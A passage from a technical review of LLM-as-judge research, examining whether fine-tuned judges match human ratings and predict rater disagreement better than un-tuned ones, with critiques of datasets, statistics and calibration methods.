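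The average for the single-score models is doubtful. AceMath and Skywork-Gemma, a 27-billion-parameter model, have identical English accuracies in seven of eight genres, so one row is probably a copying error. The large swings between genres may also be largely due to small samples. For example, AceMath's 18% on Chinese poetry looks like 2 correct answers out of 11.

A later experiment supports the explanation from matching labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, ran six published reward models on LitBench, and they scored between 57% and 70%, all below the 73% that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached without tuning. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 12B on 12,000 critiques that people had written for HelpSteer3, a collection of comparisons between chatbot replies. On HelpSteer3 itself, Qwen stayed at 72% and Gemma rose from 71% to 74%. On LitBench, both got worse:

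| Training | Qwen3-4B, LitBench | Gemma 3 12B, LitBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 67.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on HelpSteer3 critiques | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on 60,000 mixed pairs, rewarding correct verdicts | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| The same pairs, also rewarding good critiques | 65.7% | 69.6% |

The mixed pairs included some from LitBench's own training set, along with mathematics, code and safety. In the last row, a helper model trained on the human critiques lists the points that a good critique should cover. The judge earns extra reward for covering them correctly, but only if its verdict is right. This helped, but both judges still scored well below the 78% reached by the models that Fein and colleagues trained on LitBench alone.

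Claude 3.7 Sonnet is old, and a current model might close the remaining 5-point gap. But recent models also have trouble judging writing. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 compared sections of published academic papers with versions that the two models had written. They ranked the AI versions above the experts' originals, both when comparing them directly and when using a model-written rubric. Rubrics optimized on examples of good human writing reversed the ranking on new papers. Counting the preference for the AI versions as an error assumes that the published version is better, which must sometimes be false, but a general preference for AI text would be a serious fault in a judge of taste.

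*StoryAlign* (2026) reports a related weakness in a widely used automatic method for scoring stories. The method picked the preferred story in 94% of pairs when AI had written both, but in only 54% when a person had written one of them. Testing only on AI-written texts can miss this problem.

### Judges that agree with one another but not with people

The least encouraging evidence on fine-tuning comes from India. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, studied 42 judges, 15 of them un-tuned and the rest adapted by training or by examples in the prompt. Their best-known result, that judges reach only 58–66% of human agreement on subjective qualities, concerns five un-tuned judges. These judges and three human raters scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between the scores of each kind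 of pair:

| Quality | Two judges | Two raters | A judge and a rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two qualities, the judges agreed with one another about as well as people did, but the correlation between a judge and a person was only 58% and 66% of that between two people. Agreement among judges is therefore poor evidence that they agree with people. On task quality, which has checkable requirements, the judge-person correlation was 88% of that between two people. Mukherjee and colleagues class hallucinations as subjective, which is debatable because whether an answer contains unsupported claims is partly a matter of fact.

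Each of these correlations can be pictured as an angle between two arrows, one for the judge and one for the raters. The judge's arrow has one coordinate per answer, equal to the judge's score for that answer minus its average score. The arrow's length shows how widely the scores vary, and its direction shows which answers the judge rates above or below average. The raters' arrow is built the same way, and the cosine of the angle between the two arrows is the correlation between the two sets of scores. At 0° the judge and the raters rank the answers identically, and at 90° their scores are uncorrelated.

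Suppose raters give four answers 0, 0, 2 and 2, while a judge gives them 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1. The judge's scores vary too little and are uncorrelated with the raters' scores. Stretching them to 0, 2, 0 and 2 gives the right spread, but the correlation is still zero (an angle of 90°). According to Mukherjee and colleagues, training has much the same effect, widening the spread of a judge's scores without making them correlate better with people's.

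They fine-tuned three open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters on a different set of questions, about health, in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, using a pool of 5,683 human labels. Training increased the spread of the judges' scores from about a third of the human spread to 1.07 times it, while the angle stayed between 87° and 88°.

However, the judges' average correlation with the raters rose from 0.081 to 0.129. This improvement is hard to see in the angle because angles change slowly near 90°. For a single list of scores, the same rise in correlation would reduce the angle only from 85.4° to 82.6°. The reported angle also covers four qualities at once and reflects only the direction in which judge and raters match worst. Its margin of error spans about 6°, so a change of 3° might easily not show up.

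Mukherjee and colleagues also split the change in each judge's scores into parts and found that most of it was not towards the human scores. The part that was towards them made up at most 3.5% of the change's squared length. The average for fine-tuning was 2.3%, or about 15% of the length itself.

The improvement was small and unreliable. If scores followed a bell curve, a judge with a correlation of 0.081 would order two answers the same way as a rater 52.6% of the time, and a judge with a correlation of 0.129 would do so 54.1% of the time. The average also overstates the benefit of fine-tuning, because it uses only the best fine-tuned version of each model. Two of the three fine-tuned versions of Gemma had lower correlations than the original (0.102 and 0.090, compared with 0.124). On average, fine-tuning also made the judges worse at rating completeness.

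These results conflict with the positive ones less than they seem to. The 5,683 labels covered four qualities and three languages, or about 470 labels for each combination, which is close to the number at which Cao and colleagues found no average benefit. The health labels also came from 15 raters whose scores were merged without a record of who gave which, so no one can calculate how well the raters agreed. The low correlations may therefore partly reflect noisy labels. The results are a good reason not to expect much from a few thousand labels, but they can't show how well a judge tuned on ten times as many would do.

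### What decides the outcome

Noise in the test labels makes any real improvement look smaller. Suppose a share *e* of the labels contradicts the majority view of the whole population, and these errors are unrelated to the judge's own. A judge that matches the population's majority with probability *a* will then have a measured accuracy of

$$e + (1 - 2e)\,a$$

If the raters' majority label differs from the population's majority view 20% of the time (*e* = 20%), a judge that improves from 70% to 80% accuracy will appear to improve from 62% to 68%. With three raters and a population split 60/40, *e* is 35%, and the same 10-point improvement appears as only 3 points.

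Noisy training labels also do harm, and more data may not make up for them. Fein and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 395,000 pairs without requiring the winner to be the newer story, and its accuracy on LitBench levelled off at 65%. Training on 1.03 million pairs that met this requirement but weren't corrected for length raised accuracy to 70%, but the model strongly favoured longer stories. It did better when trained on the 43,827 cleaned pairs than on either larger set.

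A large, clean set of labels also helps more when the raters' standard is unusual. On the nine human-labelled collections in *JudgeProfile*, reweighting raised the average accuracy of the 21 judges from 62.3% to 67.0%, but the gain on individual collections ranged from 0.1 to 16.5 points. Un-tuned judges have little to learn from the labels when they already favour what the raters want. Upvotes on a fiction forum reflect a more particular standard. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs, they found that winning stories often had a twist or a clever punchline, and there is no special reason to expect a general-purpose judge to reward these.

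Stronger models gain less from adaptation. Full fine-tuning added 9.2 points to Qwen3.5-4B, 6.8 to the 9-billion-parameter version and 4.9 to the largest. Reweighting added 9.6 points to the weakest of the 21 judges and 2.5 to Kimi K3. This matters for the second comparison because un-tuned models keep improving, while a fine-tuned judge doesn't change until someone retrains it. A 5-point lead over a model from early 2025 is therefore weak evidence of a lead over one from late 2026.

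The un-tuned judge also needs a good prompt, or the comparison mostly measures the prompt. Fein and colleagues wrote six prompts and chose among them using 500 labelled pairs. Some prompts asked which story was better, and others asked which would get more upvotes on Reddit. The labels record which story got more upvotes, so a judge asked which is better can lose points for preferring a different story from Reddit users.

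Putting human-rated examples in the prompt can work about as well as fine-tuning on a few thousand labels. In the Indian health data, Mukherjee and colleagues showed each judge up to three such examples for every combination of language and quality. The average correlation with the raters was 0.122, compared with 0.129 after fine-tuning. One model, Sarvam-M, reached 0.184 with examples and no more than 0.127 with ordinary fine-tuning, while Aya Expanse rose only from 0.011 to 0.019 with examples but reached 0.098 with fine-tuning. Because the better method varied by model, a developer with a few thousand labels should try both and keep some of the labels for testing.

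## Do fine-tuned judges predict the spread of ratings better than un-tuned ones?

Fine-tuned judges have predicted the spread of ratings better than un-tuned ones in most published comparisons. But these comparisons often use different kinds of models for the tuned and un-tuned judges. A judge can also score better without getting better at identifying which texts divide people, for example by learning how often raters use each answer overall. The result also depends on how researchers get a distribution from the un-tuned model.

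### Three ways to get a distribution

To estimate the spread of ratings with a model, researchers can read its probabilities for the permitted answers, ask it the same question repeatedly and count the answers, or ask it directly for percentages, such as the share of raters who would call a post hateful. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that the probabilities are usually much more concentrated on a few answers than people's opinions are. It also describes a quicker form of counting, in which the model writes 30 answers in a single reply.

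Asking a model for percentages means asking it to predict people's ratings rather than give its own. A model may label a joke harmless with complete confidence, which would suggest that nobody objects, and still correctly estimate that a third of people will object.

Ni and colleagues compared percentages stated by the model with counts of ten sampled answers in 120 matched settings. The stated percentages tracked the raters' disagreement better in 95% of the settings and came closer to the true share on divisive items in 98%. But they were better at predicting the majority answer in only 28%.

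This test put sampling at a disadvantage because the sampling prompt asked for the answer that most raters would give. An ideal forecaster would give the same answer all ten times, however the raters split. But other evidence also favours percentages. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* cites an earlier study by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto that ranked percentages above both token probabilities and written-out samples. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) simulated answers to public surveys, and a prompt asking for a distribution came closer to the human answers (a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.011 to 0.023) than another style of prompt did (0.056 to 0.090).

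### Why a model's variety differs from people's

The variety in sampled answers depends on the temperature setting. Raising the temperature flattens the answer probabilities for every text, whether or not people disagree about it.

Inoshita and colleagues sampled emotion labels at four temperatures. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 reduced the divergence between Llama 3.1 8B's label distribution and the human one from 0.610 to 0.568, but the correlation between the model's entropy and the raters' entropy rose only from 0.19 to 0.20. The extra randomness therefore barely improved the model's ability to predict which texts raters would disagree on.

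A model's error can also be systematic. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), repeated runs of one model on a security survey gave nearly identical distributions, yet most models' distributions were far from the human one. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) varies the model and the prompt, using seven open models and 64 versions of the prompt. But differences between models or prompts may not resemble differences between people either. According to Wang and Li's summary of recent research on this question, the match with human disagreement is partial and varies from model to model.

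### Emotions in Reddit comments

Inoshita and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of tuned and un-tuned models. They took 2,000 comments from GoEmotions: 500 on which all raters chose the same emotion, 500 on which no two raters shared a label, and 1,000 with partial agreement. Four un-tuned models labelled each comment 40 times. The fine-tuned model was a version of RoBERTa that someone else had trained on GoEmotions.

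The table gives each model's average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the raters. This is the square of the distance described earlier. It uses base-2 logarithms, so it runs from 0 to 1. The figures for comments on which raters disagreed are calculated from the published averages.

| Model | All comments | Unanimous comments | Other comments | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
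| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

RoBERTa had the lowest divergence and about twice the entropy correlation of any other model. But its lead was largest on the unanimous comments, where there was no disagreement to predict. A model that always gave the raters' choice about 80% of the probability would score 0.10 on these comments. The un-tuned models' scores correspond to giving it between 24% and 50%.

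Some of this gap comes from the instructions. In *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), raters received a definition and examples of each emotion, and were told to mark only emotions they were reasonably confident about and to choose "neutral" if unsure. The un-tuned models got only a list of emotions and an instruction to select all that applied. Three of them chose "disapproval" 16 to 27 percentage points more often than the raters did, and "neutral" 4 to 14 points less often. Training on the raters' labels would correct these differences, but a prompt with the original instructions might correct some of them too.

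Qwen3-8B had the lowest divergence of the un-tuned models because it favored "neutral", a safe guess that accounts for 26% of all labels in GoEmotions. It chose "neutral" 16 points more often than the raters did. Its entropy correlation was almost the same as the other un-tuned models'. On a second dataset, EmoBank, where people rated the emotional tone of sentences from 1 to 5, Qwen again had the smallest average error because it kept its scores near the middle, but its scores correlated least with the raters'. The EmoBank comparison doesn't show whether fine-tuning improves predictions of the spread of ratings, because it included no tuned model and covered only average ratings.

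The un-tuned models matched the raters best on emotions with obvious keywords. Across comments, the correlation between a model's probability for gratitude and the share of raters who chose it ranged from 0.63 to 0.76, compared with 0.10 to 0.15 for approval. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that the models miss emotions that depend on context. That is plausible, but Demszky and colleagues found that the raters agreed most about gratitude and least about grief and nervousness. Some low correlations may therefore reflect disagreement among the raters, since a model can't closely match labels that are mostly noise.

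### What RoBERTa had already seen

Inoshita and colleagues don't say whether they excluded the comments RoBERTa had trained on, but they probably kept them. Demszky and colleagues prepared the standard version of the data by dropping every label that only one rater had chosen. They then removed the comments left without a label and put 80% of the rest in a training set. Hugging Face, which hosts the data, lists 43,410 of the 54,263 comments as training data.

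The 500 comments without a shared label can't have been in that training set or in the official test set, so Inoshita and colleagues must have sampled at least those from the full collection. If they drew the other 1,500 the same way, RoBERTa had trained on about 1,200 of them, or 60% of the 2,000 comments in their test.

This could inflate both of RoBERTa's results. The model may have memorized some labels, which would lower its divergence. Models also tend to be more confident about texts they have trained on. RoBERTa trained on none of the most divisive comments, so its entropy would be higher on them partly for that reason. The effect may be small, since SamLowe, who made the model, reports only three passes through the data in *roberta base go emotions*. Repeating the comparison on the official test set would be an easy way to check.

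RoBERTa was also trained on aggregated labels. Each comment had only the labels that at least two raters had chosen, usually a single label, so the training data didn't show how the votes split. The model could still learn something about disagreement, because small panels reach inconsistent verdicts on similar comments. It would presumably learn more from individual votes, and *SHALA-LLM* (2026) builds its training distributions from the raters' raw responses.

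RoBERTa's divergence might also have been higher or lower if its outputs had been converted into a distribution differently. SamLowe describes a model with 28 separate yes-or-no probabilities, which needn't add up to 1, while Inoshita and colleagues say they used a softmax over all the emotions. If one emotion has a logit of 2 and the other 27 have logits of −4, softmax gives the first emotion 94%, while dividing each yes-or-no probability by the total of all 28 gives it 64%.

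Inoshita and colleagues conclude that closing the gap takes fine-tuning on the task's own data, not a larger model. Their experiment can't show this, because two of the un-tuned models have 8 billion parameters and the other two are smaller, cheaper models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The prompt also asked the models for their own reading of each comment, not to predict the raters' answers.

### Hate speech, emotions and chatbot replies

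Ni and colleagues asked un-tuned models to predict raters' judgments on three tasks: spotting hate speech in posts from Gab, choosing the better chatbot reply in HelpSteer2, and spotting emotions in GoEmotions, grouped as positive, negative or ambiguous. The models ranged from 8 to 671 billion parameters. The researchers tested each size in 12 prompting settings, which combined examples or no examples, percentages or samples, and three reasoning conditions.

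They compared these with two much smaller models, ModernBERT and DeBERTa-V3. They fine-tuned both to predict the share of raters who chose the positive answer, using squared error as the loss. They trained on 2,000 items for hate speech, 2,000 for emotions and 1,250 for chatbot replies, each with at least four raters.

Each of the five datasets had a test set of 1,000 random items and another of 200 divisive items, on which between a third and half of the raters were in the minority. The error is the average gap between the predicted and actual shares. The variance correlation works like the entropy correlation but uses *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when raters split evenly. The table gives the best tuned result and then the best un-tuned result from stated percentages:

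| Dataset | Variance correlation, random items | Error, random items | Error, divisive items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies | 0.02, 0.23 | 0.27, 0.23 | 0.09, 0.17 |
| Hate speech | 0.55, 0.46 | 0.12, 0.14 | 0.25, 0.18 |
| Positive emotions | 0.34, 0.27 | 0.18, 0.20 | 0.15, 0.18 |
| Negative emotions | 0.53, 0.44 | 0.17, 0.20 | 0.15, 0.16 |
| Ambiguous emotions | 0.29, 0.18 | 0.19, 0.23 | 0.14, 0.16 |

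The tuned models did better on the emotion datasets and on random hate-speech posts, but the un-tuned models did better on random pairs of chatbot replies and on divisive hate-speech posts. Each un-tuned figure in the table is the best of 30 combinations of model and prompt, chosen using the test items, so a developer who picked one combination in advance would usually get worse results.

On chatbot replies, the tuned models could barely predict which pairs people would disagree about, yet they had by far the lowest error on the divisive pairs. They were also poor at picking the majority's favourite, with an F1 score of at most 0.58, compared with 0.74 for the best un-tuned model. They apparently learned little from the 1,250 training pairs and probably predicted a split close to 50-50 for most pairs, which gives a low error when every pair in the test is divisive.

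A judge that always answered 50% would be wrong by at most 0.17 on the divisive items, and by exactly 0.10 when five raters split 3–2. It would beat every model in the table on the divisive hate-speech posts and on the divisive emotion comments, where no comment had more than five raters and its error couldn't exceed 0.10. A low error on these items therefore isn't evidence that a model can recognize controversy. The random items are a better test because they include both agreement and disagreement.

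Even the random emotion items are ones on which raters disagreed unusually often. Demszky and colleagues gave each comment three raters, and added two more only if the first three had no label in common. Ni and colleagues kept only comments with at least four raters, so their sample came from the one-third of the collection where the first three had disagreed. Grouping the 27 emotions into broader classes removes some of that disagreement, but the scores may not apply to ordinary comments.

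### Reasoning, examples and scale

Models trained to reason on problems with one correct answer did worse than ordinary chat models on the divisive items. To find out why, Ni and colleagues read 40 hate-speech posts on which DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its chat model V3 differed most. In 85% of cases, R1 focused on the guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way, while V3 took people's different backgrounds into account. For instance, R1 didn't count "the left" as a protected group, but V3's answer noted that people on the left might take offence.

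V3's predictions were closer to an even split in 87.5% of these cases. This alone could explain the result, because predictions near an even split do well on divisive items. They can be far off on other items. No rater called the post "DEFEND EUROPA" hate speech, but a chat model predicted that 60% would, compared with 30% for its reasoning counterpart. The reasoning models had the higher variance correlation in 40% of comparisons, which isn't significantly different from half. So this kind of training may change how decisive a model's predictions are more than how well it identifies what divides people.

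Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. When ordinary chat models wrote out their reasoning first, the variance correlation improved in 64% of comparisons and the error on divisive items fell in 70%. Reasoning before scoring did narrow the spread of GPT-4o's own verdicts in the earlier result, but asking for a percentage avoids this because the model can argue for several views and then estimate how many people hold each. Forcing the reasoning models to think for longer rarely made a significant difference.

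Adding five examples that showed how raters actually split helped on some tasks and hurt on others. On random hate-speech posts, the examples improved both the error and the variance correlation in 80% of comparisons. On chatbot replies, they increased the error in every comparison. Ni and colleagues couldn't explain the difference, so a developer has to test examples on each new task.

Larger models predicted the majority answer better in 87% of settings, but the variance correlation improved with size in only 73%, and the error on divisive items fell in only 57%. On negative emotions, larger models tended to be worse at predicting disagreement. The five sizes come from different model families, so other differences between the models may have affected the trend.

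The newest of these models date from early 2025. Lail's later test of GPT-5.6 Terra on ChaosNLI suggests that the problem persists, but the test didn't include a fine-tuned judge, so it can't show whether tuning still gives an advantage over a current model.

### How much of the gain is knowledge of controversy?

A tuned judge's better scores help a developer find the items that need a larger panel only if those scores come from predicting which items raters disagree on.

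For items with two answers, the average squared error between the judge's predicted shares *q* and the raters' shares *p* splits exactly into three parts:

$$\text{MSE} = (\bar{q} - \bar{p})^2 + (s_q - s_p)^2 + 2\,s_q s_p\,(1 - r)$$

The bars mark averages over all items, *s* is the standard deviation across items, and *r* is the correlation between the predicted and actual shares. The first part grows when the average predicted share differs from the average actual share. The middle part grows when predictions vary too much or too little from item to item. Only the last part depends on whether each prediction is matched to the right item.

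Suppose that, on average, 20% of raters call a post hateful, with a standard deviation of 25 points across posts. An un-tuned judge predicts 35% on average, with a standard deviation of 30 points and a correlation of 0.4 with the actual percentages. Its mean squared error is 0.115, worse than the 0.0625 from predicting 20% for every post. Shifting its average to 20% and reducing its standard deviation to 10 points, the best value for that correlation, lowers the error to 0.0525 without any new information about individual posts. A tuned judge with a correlation of 0.6 and the best average and standard deviation would have an error of 0.040. In this example, 83% of the improvement from 0.115 to 0.040 comes from correcting the average and standard deviation.

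Survey research shows that models can predict averages well without predicting the spread of answers well. According to *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), earlier studies found that fine-tuning on survey data brings predicted distributions closer to those of human groups, but these studies compared only groups, not individuals. The models in *When Synthetic Users Fail* matched the overall distribution very closely, yet at best tied with simple statistical baselines at predicting one person's answer. *Beyond Averages* (2026) simulated a shopping survey with un-tuned models. The models estimated average purchase quantities well, but none predicted the distribution of quantities better than a baseline that gave the same distribution for every experimental condition.

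On GoEmotions, differences in the models' general tendencies explain only part of RoBERTa's lead. Inoshita and colleagues used human labels to correct the un-tuned models' outputs, but the best version of each still had a divergence of 0.45 to 0.52, well above RoBERTa's 0.30. RoBERTa's predictions must therefore have drawn on more information about individual comments, whether from general patterns or from having seen the comments before. Much of this advantage came from better predictions of the most common answer. Comments on which all raters agreed make up a quarter of the test but account for 34% to 40% of RoBERTa's lead over each uncorrected model.

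The correlations are better evidence that tuning teaches a model which items raters disagree on. RoBERTa's entropy correlation was twice as high as the un-tuned models', though it had probably seen most of the comments. Ni and colleagues' tuned models had a higher variance correlation than the best un-tuned model on four of five datasets, by a modest 0.06 to 0.11. The exception was the chatbot replies, the task closest to what most judges do.

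Even the correlation between predicted and human variance can improve merely because a model learns the right average. Suppose 5% of raters call one post hateful and 50% call another hateful, while an un-tuned judge predicts 50% and 80%. The judge's predictions make the first post look more divisive, although raters disagree more about the second. Subtracting 40 points from both predictions gives 10% and 40%, which corrects the order. Ni and colleagues didn't adjust their un-tuned models in this way, so some of the tuned models' advantage may come from fixing a general lean towards one answer.

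## Can an un-tuned judge be corrected without changing its weights?

Developers can bring an un-tuned judge much closer to human ratings without changing its weights. The simplest corrections need no human labels, because they only change how a developer reads the judge's verdict. Others put human ratings in the prompt or use them to adjust the judge's probabilities, and the most involved ones train a small addition to the model. Most of these methods are good at fixing how a judge uses the rating scale but less good at helping it tell texts apart, where fine-tuning keeps an advantage.

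### Using the mean instead of the top answer

Averaging a judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, can separate two replies that share the same most likely score. This requires access to the probabilities but no human labels.

Wang and colleagues tested this on RewardBench, 2,985 pairs of replies in which people have verified which is better. The table gives each judge's accuracy when it scored the replies without first writing an explanation. Prometheus is a judge that other researchers had already fine-tuned.

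| Judge | Top answer | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Almost all of the gain comes from breaking ties. Llama's top answers tied on 35% of the pairs, and a tie counts as half right. The mean picked the better reply in 69% of those pairs, which adds 0.35 × (69% − 50%), or roughly 6.7 of the 7.1 points. On the remaining pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate.

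Averaging also helps when a judge's verdict depends on the order of the replies. Suppose it gives reply A a 90% probability when A comes first and 40% when A comes second. The verdicts conflict, but the average probability of 65% favours A. When Llama explained its reasoning and could declare a tie, averaging the probabilities before choosing a winner raised its accuracy from 57% to 73%.

The mean usually works better if the judge doesn't explain itself first. Leaving out the explanation improved accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons in which judges gave scores. But small judges that named a winner directly were often less accurate without the explanation. For example, Prometheus's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75% to 33%.

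These accuracy figures measure agreement with the consensus on pairs with a clear winner, since the MT-Bench figures cover only the 1,132 of 1,814 pairs on which raters were unanimous. On all 1,814 pairs, using the mean lowered GPT-4o's squared error against the average human vote from 0.145 to 0.097. In all six of their comparisons, Wang and Li also found that a model's full probabilities were closer than its top answer alone to the share of raters who chose each option. The top answer alone is a weak baseline, though, because it puts all the probability on one option.

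The spread of the probabilities is still a poor guide to disagreement among human raters. Across 961 MT-Bench pairs with several human votes each, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's verdicts had a rank correlation of only 0.19 to 0.27 with the standard deviation of the votes. On HelpSteer2, the correlation was 0.36 for ratings of correctness and about zero for complexity and verbosity. Some of the spread apparently comes from a bias toward round numbers rather than from differences of opinion. On a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o gave each multiple of five an average probability of 3.6% and each neighbouring number 0.2%.

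### Showing the judge human ratings

A developer who already has some ratings can put them in the judge's prompt. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) did this for AI assistants that read a user's emails, calendar and files before writing a message. Raters compared two messages for each request, marked whether each one leaked sensitive information or left out something the task needed, and explained their answers. A judge scoring another message for the same request then saw the two rated messages, the ratings and the explanations, with instructions to treat the ratings as guidance that might be wrong.

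To test the method, the researchers carefully labelled 60 messages themselves. The table shows the average agreement between those labels and four judges, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agreement is measured with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance.

| Source of the verdict | Leaks | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with no ratings | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Judge with ratings of the other message | 0.54 | 0.37 |
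| Judge with ratings of both messages | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Majority vote of the raters | 0.62 | 0.39 |

The second row is the best guide to how the judge would perform in practice, where it scores new messages that nobody has rated. In the third row, the judge could copy the raters' answer. The figures are also noisy because they come from only 60 messages. GPT-5.5's agreement on leaks rose from 0.59 to 0.67 with one set of ratings and fell back to 0.59 with both.

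The judges also agreed with one another much more after reading the ratings, with the average kappa on leaks rising from 0.47 to 0.71. This is weaker evidence of better judgment, because judges that read the same ratings will tend to agree even where the ratings are wrong.

The method needs ratings from only two or three people for each request, but it can't help with a request that nobody has rated. It therefore suits a fixed test set or a set of training prompts that a model answers many times.

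When Tamber and colleagues used judges as the reward for training small assistants, an un-tuned judge given the ratings worked better than a fine-tuned one. The share of messages from Nemotron-3-Nano-4B that neither leaked nor omitted anything rose from 19% to 26% with the fine-tuned judge and to 33% with the un-tuned judge. The order was the same for two Qwen models. Without the ratings, un-tuned judges made the assistants worse. The comparison isn't quite fair to fine-tuning, however. The fine-tuned judge was trained on preferences and leak labels but not on the omission labels or the explanations, so little in its training taught it to penalize omissions.

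### Adjusting the probabilities

Post-hoc calibration uses human ratings to fit a small function that adjusts the judge's probabilities to match those ratings more closely. The function's input might be a 1% chance that a text gets a low rating, 9% for medium and 90% for high.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number *T*. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With *T* = 2, the square roots are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.95, so the new probabilities are about 7%, 22% and 70%. The judge becomes less confident, but "high" remains its top answer. The developer chooses the *T* that gives the best score on texts that people have rated.

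If this judge is also too generous, it needs a function that can change the order. Dirichlet calibration computes

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(W \ln q + b)$$

where *q* is the list of the judge's probabilities. The numbers in *b* make each rating more or less likely across all texts, while the table of numbers *W* lets the judge's probability for one rating affect the prediction for another. In the example, suppose *W* takes the same square roots as before and *b* doubles the weight of "low" and multiplies that of "medium" by five. The weights become 0.20, 1.50 and 0.95, or about 8%, 57% and 36%. The top answer is now "medium". (The method shares a name with the Dirichlet prior but adds no imaginary ratings.)

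On a five-point scale, temperature scaling fits one parameter and Dirichlet calibration fits 30. Both take only the judge's probabilities as input, so if the judge gives a divisive joke and a harmless one the same probabilities, their calibrated predictions will also be the same.

With Dirichlet calibration, Lyu and colleagues' un-tuned judge, Qwen2.5-7B, had a mean Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.377 on 14 rating tasks. A much cruder method came close, at 0.393. It keeps only the judge's top answer and predicts the average rating distribution of the training texts that received the same top answer. On a five-point scale, this is a lookup table with five rows.

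The lookup table's success suggests that calibration helps mainly by learning how often raters use each answer. About 85% of the expert ratings for consistency and fluency in SummEval are 5s, so a calibrator that has learned this can do well on those tasks with very little information about any particular summary. On consistency, Dirichlet calibration reduced the distance from 0.772 to 0.209, and the lookup table reduced it to 0.214.

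*Post-hoc Alignment of LLM-judges to Human Judgment Distribution* (Steindl et al., 2026) introduces NAPHA, a method that corrects confident and uncertain verdicts differently. According to Lyu and colleagues, it sorts items into three equal groups by the entropy of the judge's distribution, then trains a small neural network for each group to match the share of raters who chose each answer.

Lyu and colleagues rebuilt NAPHA without its original code and measured a mean distance of 0.449. A single network for all the items did better, at 0.416. But they tested NAPHA under unfavourable conditions. Steindl and colleagues designed it for percentages that a model writes out, whereas Lyu and colleagues used token probabilities, which are often extreme. A network can hardly distinguish 0.001 from 0.00001 unless it receives their logarithms, and with logarithms NAPHA's distance fell to 0.396. NAPHA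 also splits the items among three networks, which left each with only about 72 in the smallest tasks. The results are a reason to try Dirichlet calibration first, but they don't show how well NAPHA works on written percentages.

Some providers hide the probabilities, so several methods use the judge's written output instead. *SAJA* prompts the judge for scores on several criteria in a single call and trains a small model to convert them into a human-like score. *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2026) uses both the judge's score and its written rationale. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) fits a statistical model that can also include features of the text, such as its length, and tests which of them explain the gap between the judge and people. With this extra information, two texts with the same score can receive different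 corrections.

### Learning part of the prompt

A written prompt enters a language model as a series of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token. Soft prompt tuning puts extra vectors, which don't correspond to any word, in front of these. Training adjusts the extra vectors to make the human label more likely, without changing the model's weights.

*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop et al., 2026) applied the method to replies from shopping chatbots. Three people had rated each reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. The researchers trained on the rounded mean scores of 9,615 replies, which took nearly 29,000 ratings for each quality, and tested on another 1,941. Each judge learned 32 vectors per quality. For Llama 3.1 8B, these vectors contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with the model's 8 billion weights.

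The vectors improved agreement with the raters for all four judges on all three qualities. The adapted Qwen3.5-9B agreed with the raters more closely than two hosted judges, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, did on every quality.

However, the judges started with a poor prompt. It contained a short rubric that asked for a toxicity score but reserved 5 for polite replies and 1 for hate speech, so a judge could easily read the scale backwards. Replacing it with the full guideline that the raters had used made a huge difference to Krippendorff's alpha, which is below zero when agreement is worse than chance:

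| Judge, toxicity | Short rubric | Full guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.398 | 0.757 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.539 | 0.644 |

With the short rubric and trained vectors, Llama averaged an alpha of 0.752 over three training runs. The full guideline alone achieved 92% of that improvement without training. Even reversing Llama's scores, so that a 1 became a 5, raised its alpha from −0.539 to 0.391. Qwen, by contrast, gave mostly 1s and 2s where the raters gave mostly 4s and 5s. Adding random, untrained vectors also sometimes improved the worst judges, perhaps because it disrupted this scoring pattern.

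A weak prompt therefore makes tuning look more valuable than it is. If training mainly teaches a judge which end of the scale is which, the improvement looks like better judgment, although one clear sentence in the prompt might have achieved it. The hosted GPT judges also had only the short rubric, so the results can't show that the adapted Qwen would beat them if they had proper instructions. Janusko and colleagues used the test set to choose between two ways of initializing the vectors, which slightly favours the adapted judges.

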